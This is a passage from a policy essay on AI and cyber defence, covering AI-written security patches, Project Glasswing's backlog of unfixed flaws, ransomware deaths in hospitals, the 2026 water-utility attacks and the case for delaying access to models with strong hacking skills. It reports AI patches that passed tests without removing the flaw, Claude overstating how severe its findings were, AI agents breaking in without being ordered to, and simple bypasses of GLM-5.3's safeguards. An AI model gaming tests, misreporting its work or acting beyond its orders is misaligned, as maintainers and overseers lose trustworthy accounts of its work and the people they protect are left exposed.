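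A flaw counted if any of the seven systems found it, so these totals overstate what an organisation could expect from one system. But the work was quick and cheap, averaging 45 minutes per patch and about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

AI models did worse in later tests on harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent, complex flaws. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program otherwise working as before, which was the standard for passing. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to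 hide flaws, add new ones or change how a program behaves than to fix known flaws.

The researchers chose the six flaws for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often AI fails on ordinary ones, and stronger models have appeared since. Human programmers also write bad patches. Software makers later revised or withdrew 18% of the patches in Beattie and colleagues' sample from around 2000. More worryingly, some of the AI patches passed their tests, so a maintainer who relied on the tests would have thought the flaw was gone.

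Companies that use AI to write security fixes have mostly kept a person in charge of approving them. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and researchers reviewed each one first. Anthropic's *Claude Security* product page describes a tool that drafts a patch for every confirmed finding but ships nothing without the customer's approval. Such tools can do much of the typing and some of the diagnosis, but the reviewer still has to understand the program.

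### Project Glasswing's backlog

The largest public record of what happens after AI finds flaws comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its strongest models to secure important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of these flaws, shown below as of 2 November.

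| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers in a released patch | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without a check by outside firms, so the reported flaws are not simply a subset of those the firms confirmed. The firms had also confirmed thousands of flaws that Anthropic had yet to report. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

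VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, taken from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's other entries: 4,866 reported but not marked fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

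The two sources give almost the same number of reports, since 217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083, but they differ on how many led to a fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two, found that Anthropic counts 629 flaws with a released fix but marks only 217 of them as fixed in the ledger. The ledger omits most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain the gap.

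The trend, like the total, depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reports only 15 new fixes between early September and November, and its researcher Patrick Garrity concludes that fixing has stalled. But Anthropic's own count of fixed flaws rose by 208 over the same two months, from the 421 given in Garrity's September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). VulnCheck also takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first, whereas Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another Anthropic finding.

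Even Anthropic's figures show fixes falling far behind reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) had recorded 1,596 reports and 97 fixes by 22 May. Over the next 23 weeks, Anthropic added about 150 reports a week and maintainers fixed about 23. The pace of fixing was much the same before and after September. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 findings that still lack a fix.

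Some of those findings will turn out to be false or not worth fixing, and many reached maintainers only in October, so the early reports are a fairer test. If all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed about 39% of that group in more than five months (somewhat more if Anthropic has since withdrawn some of those reports). The true share is presumably lower. Google's Project Zero, a team of human security researchers, says software makers met its deadline, normally 90 days, for 97% of the flaws it reported.

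Murphy and Stone used the Project Zero figure in 2025 to argue that writing fixes wasn't the bottleneck. That may still be true of large software companies, but Glasswing suggests it is no longer true of volunteers who maintain free software. CSO Online's *Project Glasswing has uncovered 10,000 vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that some of them asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches. In its reporting policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic promises to include a draft patch where its tools can produce one, but the maintainer still has to turn the draft into something fit to release.

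Poor reports also take up maintainers' time. The data-transfer tool curl received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November its maintainers had ruled on 25 of the 34 they had published, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 94% accuracy figure, which covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. But maintainers who ask for unchecked reports have to check them themselves. Claude also exaggerates how serious the flaws are. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high-severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

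Better-prepared reports seem to help. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search, checks each finding and prepares a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. It says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Well-staffed projects can also handle more reports. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla employs engineers to write the fixes, and Firefox normally updates itself, so users have little to do.

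The public counts also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own products, so the total number of fixes is higher than 629. The unfixed flaws have caused little known harm so far. VulnCheck has evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs that it credits to Anthropic. But most of the rest of the backlog is still secret, and it stays harmless only as long as attackers don't find the same flaws with their own tools. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others can find them independently.

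### Testing, installing and watching

A released fix still has to reach the machines that need it. Anthropic's list includes publicly recorded flaws in open62541, a library for industrial equipment, and in DHIS2, a platform that many governments use for health data.

Suppose a utility's controller contains the software library open62541, whose developers publish a fix for a flaw. The controller's maker then takes 60 days to build and test an update, and the utility takes another 43 to install it. An attacker needs 14 days to write an exploit from the public fix, so the utility is exposed for 60 + 43 − 14 = 89 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, exposure rises to 102 days. Halving the maker's time would then reduce it to 72, but finding the flaw sooner wouldn't change it.

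This is why Lohn expects AI to help defenders more by testing updates than by writing them. A model could read a hospital's settings, predict which programs an update might break and run the relevant checks on a copy of the system. There is much less public evidence that AI saves time in testing updates than in finding flaws. AI can prepare the tests for an infusion pump or a protective relay, but someone still has to run some of them on the real device, and a plant has to wait for its maintenance window.

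Ordinary automation has done more than AI to help organisations install security updates faster. Microsoft's hotpatching, for example, lets many business computers install most monthly updates without restarting. Cloud software avoids much of the delay because the supplier patches it for every customer at once. Murphy and Stone note that suppliers fix cloud software faster than customers fix software on their own machines. A hospital can move its email to the cloud, but not the computer inside an MRI scanner.

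AI already helps some institutions watch for intruders. St. Luke's University Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, told Microsoft that an AI agent for sorting suspected fraudulent emails saves it nearly 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu found in 2024 that organisations resolved security incidents about 30% faster three months after adopting the company's AI assistant. Microsoft sells both products, and the organisations that adopted them may have been improving anyway.

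A 30% gain is useful but small compared with the recent gain in attack speed. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the median time for a successful attack fell by 64% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The two percentages measure different things, since resolving an incident includes cleaning up afterwards. Defenders could respond much faster by letting AI agents cut off suspicious machines without human approval. Lohn warns that such agents make mistakes and that attackers may learn to provoke them. In a hospital, an agent that wrongly disconnects the patient records system causes the same disruption as an attack, so the hospital has good reason to keep a person involved in the decision, even if that slows the response.

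## Could slow adaptation lead to a catastrophe?

Even a serious cyber attack usually disrupts one organisation for about a month. A catastrophe would be something much larger, such as thousands of deaths, or a region without power, water or hospital care for weeks. No known cyber attack has caused harm on that scale.

Unpatched systems can lead to a catastrophe only if four conditions hold. Somebody must want to cause the damage, or not care whether they do. The attack must reach the equipment that provides the essential service, such as a water utility's pumps, and not only its billing system. It must hit many institutions at about the same time, so that they can't fill in for one another. And those institutions must take longer to recover than people can manage without them.

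Judging the four conditions separately and multiplying their probabilities can badly understate the risk of a catastrophe, because the conditions may not be independent. A government that spends a year preparing to sabotage water supplies, for example, will look for access to the pumps, and will look in many towns. To use invented numbers, if such an attempt has a 10% chance, and each of the three remaining conditions then has a 50% chance, the chance of a catastrophe is $0.1 \times 0.5^3$, or 1.25%. That is 125 times the 0.01% chance if all four conditions were independent and each had a 10% chance of holding.

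### Patient deaths from ransomware

The best evidence on deaths comes from American hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay compiled a list of 374 ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. Seventy-four of the attacks hit 163 hospitals, about 4% of the country's hospitals. The researchers linked the list to insurance claims from Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

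Attacked hospitals were busier and less often rural than others, so simply comparing death rates would mislead. But no hospital characteristic consistently predicted when an attack would come. The researchers therefore compared the change at attacked hospitals with the change over the same weeks at other hospitals in the state. In simplified form, if $D$ is the share of patients who died,

$$\text{effect} = (D^{\text{attacked}}_{\text{during}} - D^{\text{attacked}}_{\text{before}}) - (D^{\text{other}}_{\text{during}} - D^{\text{other}}_{\text{before}})$$

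The researchers excluded hospitals near the attacked one from the comparison, because those hospitals might have been taking its patients. Their main result on deaths covers patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. New admissions would be a worse test, because ambulances take some of the sickest people elsewhere.

Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17–25% fewer patients in the first week. Deaths among patients rose by 20–35% in the 2023 version of the study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ransomware attacks might increase in-hospital mortality by up to 35%*, and by 34–38% in the version published in a journal (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). The journal version uses a different comparison group, hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, which probably resemble the attacked hospitals more closely. Patient numbers recovered within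 three weeks, according to its abstract, which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

SecureWorld (2024) reports that deaths rose from about three in every 100 hospitalised Medicare patients to four. In a 2023 article for the health news site STAT, the researchers estimated that the attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in six years, or roughly one for every two to four hospitals attacked. The true toll is probably higher, because the claims data leave out most younger patients and everyone in private Medicare plans, but even several times as many deaths would be far from a catastrophe.

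The toll might have been worse without other hospitals nearby. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, with no sign of more deaths among the people they admitted. But researchers in San Diego found that during a 2021 attack on a local hospital group, the share of patients with cardiac arrest outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at two nearby hospitals that were not attacked. Those percentages come from a few dozen patients, so they are much weaker evidence than the national study, but they suggest that nearby hospitals can be overwhelmed.

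### When every hospital has the same flaw

If each of a country's 1,000 hospitals has an independent 1% chance per year of an attack that shuts it down, the country can expect an average of ten hospital shutdowns a year. The average is also ten if the only danger is a flaw in a program all the hospitals use, with a 1% chance per year that somebody exploits it to shut them all down at once.

| | Independent risks | Shared flaw |
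|---|---|---|
| Expected shutdowns per year | 10 | 10 |
| Most years | Between 4 and 16 | None |
| A one-in-a-hundred year | About 18 | All 1,000 |

The difference is the correlation $\rho$ between one hospital's shutdown and another's. For $n$ hospitals that each have a yearly chance $p$, the variance in the number of shutdowns is

$$np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

This is 9.9 when the risks are independent ($\rho = 0$) and 9,900 when all the hospitals fail together ($\rho = 1$).

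If each hospital has 200 patients and room for 20 more, the remaining hospitals can take everyone as long as no more than 90 close. With independent risks, more than 90 practically never close at once. With the shared flaw, there is a 1% chance each year that 200,000 patients have nowhere to go, an average of 2,000 a year. The example ignores distance, and a region could run out of beds long before the country did. It also assumes that hospitals shut down completely, but attacked hospitals in the American study kept most of their patients.

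A shared flaw causes simultaneous failures only if attackers can exploit it everywhere before the first victims recover. Cheap AI labour could matter most here. Five people who each work 40 hours a week and need 23 hours per break-in can shut down about nine hospitals a week. If each hospital recovers in three weeks, no more than about 26 are down at once. AI agents working in parallel could try all 1,000 in that time, as the hacker whom Fagerland observed did with online shops. At that hacker's success rate of about 8%, about 80 hospitals would be down at once, and the rate should be much higher for a flaw present in all of them. But hospitals are harder targets than online shops, so each break-in may take both people and agents more than 23 hours.

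### NotPetya and Change Healthcare

Attacks have already spread through shared software. On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to send its users malicious code called NotPetya. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. Inside a company's network, it spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It also stole passwords and used them to spread, so one unpatched computer could be enough to infect patched ones.

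NotPetya struck 105 days after Microsoft patched a flaw it used to spread. An organisation that patched within 43 days would have closed that flaw two months before the attack, but could still have lost its computers because NotPetya also spread through stolen passwords. The attack was aimed at Ukraine but also hit the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The attackers either misjudged how far NotPetya would spread or didn't care, which is a reason not to rely too much on attackers' intentions.

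The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare affected many organizations because they relied on the same supplier. The UnitedHealth company handled about 15 billion transactions a year between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Criminals got in by using a stolen password on a remote-access service that didn't require a second proof of identity. Nine days later, they encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom.

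In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in approving treatment. One break-in hit almost the whole sector. But the hospitals' own computers and equipment mostly kept working, so doctors could still treat patients. UnitedHealth and the government also advanced billions of dollars to providers that couldn't collect payments.

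Losing a supplier that does medical work is more dangerous. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large London hospitals, led those hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

### The power and water attacks of 2026

In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. It attributed the length of the shutdown and the link to Iran to unnamed sources. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed only a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" (quoted in Zorz, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). The government said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's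 *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026). Officials have not said publicly how the attackers got in, or that they used AI.

Officials have confirmed much more about the attacks on American water utilities. Reports of incidents began on 27 July, and within days the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported victims in at least seven states. The attackers used the internet to reach Rockwell programmable logic controllers, small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. They changed the controllers' addresses and passwords, which left staff unable to monitor the equipment and in some cases unable to control it. Some utilities had flooding or lost water pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater into the pipes.

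CISA (2026) reported that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water and some ran equipment by hand for long periods. The agency later said it had seen attacks on more than 100 exposed systems in July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* attributes the higher count of states to unnamed sources. If 100 exposed systems each belonged to a different utility, those utilities would make up about 0.2% of the country's community water systems.

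The FBI and EPA's July notice does not name an attacker, but *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, attributes the attacks to Iran. Researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks describe an Iran-linked group, CyberAv3ngers, that spent 18 months building tools to tamper with such controllers and targeted American water utilities and Britain's energy sector. ThreatRoundup's summary of their work, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), stresses that the group needed no zero-days (previously unknown software flaws) because the controllers were reachable from the internet.

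Utilities had plenty of warning. The same group had taken over water controllers in 2023. On 7 April, seven US agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning about attacks on internet-connected controllers, and they updated it five days before the July attacks began. The main defence was to take the controllers off the internet, but some utilities still had not done so after almost three years. CISA notes that some of the connections ran through mobile-network modems that may not appear in a utility's records. The FBI and EPA also found that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, so an attacker who had learned to break into one could use the same method on others.

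No public evidence shows that AI played a part in the water attacks. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* links the attacks to an official warning about an AI-generated attack script, but that warning concerns Siemens controllers, not Rockwell ones. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), five US agencies describe attackers who use AI to write scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies think the attackers are mostly studying their targets and preparing for later sabotage. TechInformed points out that the agencies don't attribute this activity to Iran or anyone else.

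### How long recovery takes

Recovery times vary from hours to months, partly because an institution can restore its main service long before it has repaired its computers. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. The control centres took far longer to return to normal.

| Attack | What had to recover | Time |
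|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Electricity supply | Up to 6 hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Control centres | More than two months |
| British generator, 2026 | The plant | Four days, according to the press |
| Maersk, 2017 | 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers | Ten days |
| US hospitals, 2016–21 | Patient numbers | Within three weeks |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Main system for insurance claims | About nine months |

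In the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy contrasts "minutes to exploit" with "months to recover". The contrast holds for some of these cases, but people mostly got their electricity, shipping or hospital care back much sooner.

Recovery times from past attacks come from cases in which most other organisations were unharmed. Hospitals and utilities rely on the same security firms, equipment makers and replacement parts, so they would have to wait for help if many were attacked at once. Suppose a country had 1,000 hospitals and enough specialists to restore 50 at a time, with each hospital taking three weeks. A single attacked hospital would be back in three weeks, but if all 1,000 were attacked, the last would be back after 60 weeks. The country could shorten the wait by teaching hospital staff to rebuild their own systems from backups.

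### Why it hasn't happened yet

Decades of insecure systems have not led to a catastrophe, and sceptics can point to several reasons. One is that most attackers are criminals who want to be paid. A gang that shut every hospital in a country would have more victims than it could negotiate with, and the police and intelligence services of several governments would pursue it. AI doesn't change what such a gang wants, and could even make smaller, quieter extortion more profitable. But it increases the number of people who are able to attack. If one in 1,000 of them wants destruction for its own sake, an increase from 2,000 to 200,000 capable attackers would raise the number of such people from two to 200. Payment also played no part in the break-ins that AI agents carried out without anyone ordering them to. Simonovich thinks infrastructure operators should treat those break-ins as near-misses.

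Governments have more skill than gangs but more to lose, because their victims can retaliate with sanctions or bombs. This deterrence depends on knowing who attacked. In the British case, the public attribution to Iran still rests on unnamed sources and private researchers. If AI tools leave fewer clues, as Murphy and Stone expect, governments may feel freer to carry out small acts of sabotage. An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to get away with, because the victim would investigate far more intensively and might act on weaker proof. Deterrence is therefore likely to work best against the worst attacks, except when the attacker is a government already at war that expects to be bombed anyway.

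Physical equipment also offers protection, because software cannot turn a hand-operated valve. The FBI and EPA found that the damage to water utilities depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Many plants also have separate safety controllers that stop a process before it becomes dangerous. In 2017 attackers got malicious code into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but a mistake in the attack made the controllers shut the plant down safely.

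Cheap AI would only partly weaken this protection. It can supply knowledge of specialised equipment that attackers used to get from manuals or by buying the device, and the Siemens models in the agencies' warning include safety controllers. A better-written attack on the Saudi plant might not have triggered the shutdown. CyberAv3ngers' tools can also change the readings that operators see, so staff may not know that they need to take over. And a technician can be at only one pumping station at a time, which becomes a serious problem if 30 stations fail at once. But AI can't make a pump exceed its physical limits or get past a mechanical relief valve that no computer controls.

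Past predictions of disaster also give reason for doubt. The security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and Defense Secretary Leon Panetta gave a similar warning in 2012. Many people expected devastating cyber attacks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, which cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines, but the turbines kept generating electricity.

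Thirty-five years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a high yearly risk. If the risk had been above about 8% a year, the probability of seeing no catastrophe would have been less than 5%. At 1% a year, it would have been $0.99^{35}$, or about 70%, so the record can't rule out a risk of that size. Almost all of the record also comes from a period when a large attack needed a large team of skilled people.

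## Should wide access to more capable AI wait for defenders?

A company that builds a model with strong hacking skills can keep it private, offer it first to selected defenders, sell it widely with safeguards, or publish its weights. Delaying wide access could give slow institutions time to prepare. The benefit depends on how long anyone can hold the ability back and on what defenders do in the meantime.

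### Why a restriction can't last

Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that each new leading model costs more to build than the last, but once one company has reached a certain level of ability, the cost of matching it drops quickly. A government can therefore track the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But to keep a given ability out of criminals' hands, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year.

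Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by monitoring large stockpiles, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Toner therefore proposes treating the delay before an ability spreads as an adaptation buffer, which institutions should use to prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by temporarily holding back open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier, so that institutions start work before the model exists.

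The buffer may be too short, as Toner warns, or infrastructure operators' security practices may be too hard to change. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, as a cheap harness did on a small scale in Booz Allen's test. Toner writes that if several such threats arrive within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances".

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

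The research group Epoch AI has measured the fall in costs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. An ability that costs $C_0$ today would cost, after $t$ years,

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{13^t}$$

so $1 million becomes about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two.

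Epoch measures the cost of running a model, while Toner writes about the cost of building one. The cost of building a model limits how many laboratories can develop the capability. Once it exists, running costs limit how many attackers can afford to use it in bulk. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it.

Estimates of how fast the price falls vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites prices falling 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year on two mathematics tests, and an analysis in which the rate ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. The table applies three of these rates to the $1 million ability.

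| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | Time until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $310,000 | $96,000 | 5.9 years |
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 | 2.7 years |
| 24.5-fold | $41,000 | $1,700 | 2.2 years |

Benchmark costs may be a poor guide to the cost of an attack. The five benchmarks in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and none tests hacking. Unlike an exam question with a short answer, a break-in can take hours, and the attacker also pays for failed attempts. Attackers have other expenses, such as rented servers and stolen accounts. If AI makes up $900 of a $1,000 attack and its price falls 13-fold in a year, the cost of the attack falls only about sixfold, to $169.

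The small amount of direct evidence on hacking doesn't suggest that 13-fold is too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. If that pace held for a year, the cost would fall about 15-fold. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold fall. But tasks that both models always solve are the easy ones, so these prices are weak evidence about the hardest attacks.

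### How long the buffer is

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends any restriction on it, so the lag between the best closed and open-weight models is a reasonable measure of how much time restricting access gives defenders. AISI matched each open-weight model to a closed model of similar capability and counted the months between their releases. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar method with Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks.

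| Open-weight model | What it matched | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models 6–7 months earlier | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |
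| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | AISI's newer networks | 5 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months overall since January 2026, so they seem to trail slightly further in hacking than in general.

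These results agree fairly well, but researchers disagree about when the buffer for Claude Mythos Preview ended. Barry's estimate, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, puts that model at the level of about February, before Mythos Preview. But in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as the arrival of models comparable to Mythos Preview. By their reckoning, the buffer lasted under five months.

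Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in calling open models dangerous, but Epoch's evidence supports Anthropic when it comes to writing complete exploits. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview in this skill while still trailing it across a wider set of tests.

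Different skills can also spread at different times. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It never gained full control, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. It did complete AISI's cyber range The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. By then, an attacker could download a model able to work through a small, weakly defended network, but not one able to write the hardest exploits.

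The Decoder suggests that the gap exists because Anthropic's safeguards limit distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so few such answers would be available to copy. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also give defenders more time before open models catch up. The effect is limited because a laboratory can also train its model by having it practise. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 this way, on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

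Past lags may not predict the next one. *How far behind are open models?* points out that a gap between a closed model from September and an open one from January could describe either month. Measured lags can also be too long, because the first model to pass a threshold tends to have had some luck and researchers usually test more closed models. For planning, the important date is when today's best abilities will become public. OpenAI's newest models solved AISI's Zero Energy range in November. If open models follow four to seven months later, they will do the same between March and June 2027. Britain's NCSC likewise expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

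Many people can't run the largest open models at home. Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by up to a year. This lag gives companies that rent out computing power a few more months to notice misuse, but it doesn't stop a criminal group that can afford its own servers.

### What fits into five months

The buffer is long enough for an institution to fix particular flaws and far too short for it to change how it works.

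| Change | Time it takes | Fits into 4–7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| The median organisation fully patches one known exploited flaw | 43 days | Yes |
| A library fix reaches a substation, in the earlier example | 241 days | No |
| A nuclear plant reaches its next refuelling shutdown | Up to 18–24 months | Usually not |
| US patch deadlines for hospitals go from proposal to planned final rule | 30 months | No |
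| The UK public sector becomes resilient to known attack methods | More than 8 years | No |

This comparison slightly understates the time institutions had, because they could have started before Mythos Preview. AISI was already reporting rapid growth in models' cyber abilities in November 2025. A hospital group that had acted on that trend then would have had about nine months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, which is still less time than most of the changes in the table need.

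Extending the buffer by a few months would therefore not give hospitals enough time to finish adapting, but it would shorten the period in which they face the new ability unprepared. If a hospital needs 30 months to adapt and the buffer is 5, it is unprepared for 25 months, and a three-month extension cuts that to 22.

### Staged release in 2026

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April only to the members of Project Glasswing. The partners it named at launch were mostly large technology and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, along with the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. None of them was a hospital, utility or medical device maker. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

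This choice made sense because one fix by Microsoft can protect every hospital that installs it, while most hospitals have nobody who could use such a model well. But help for suppliers reaches institutions only through patches, and in early September, shortly after GLM-5.3's weights came out, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no fix.

OpenAI instead put GPT-5.5, which AISI rated close to Mythos Preview, on general sale with safeguards, and offered approved security users a less restricted version. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) cites sceptics who note that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. In June, OpenAI made the version for security users more capable and more permissive, and it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026). Companies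 that compete for security customers may find it hard to stay strict with them.

Martin reports that the US government used export controls the same month to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Nationality is a crude way to tell attackers from defenders, since such an order shuts out a British hospital's security staff as well as British criminals.

Z.ai then tried a brief staged release of its own, announcing on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model and the company strengthened the safeguards. That is a third of the time the median organisation needs to patch a single flaw. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

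Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended openness by arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just the few partners of closed-model companies. A rural hospital with one technician, for example, would never have become a Glasswing partner. It could run GLM-5.3 privately, without sending details of its network to anyone, though it probably lacks the necessary hardware and skills.

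Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3's weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

Wide access has not yet produced an obvious jump in harm. Epoch data, linked by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, show that cyber incidents stayed flat from the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 until about early October. That was only weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the data are weak evidence about open models. The hacker who breached more than 100 online shops that autumn used DeepSeek's models and the ordinary version of Claude Code rather than restricted models, so a staged release of Mythos could not have prevented those breaches.

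### The dispute over restriction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for lasting restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard model weights against theft, and models to refuse to help attackers. Toner accepts the underlying premises that some people would carry out massively harmful attacks if they could, that society can't reliably stop them today, and that one success might kill thousands. Harm on that scale could justify even a restriction with serious drawbacks.

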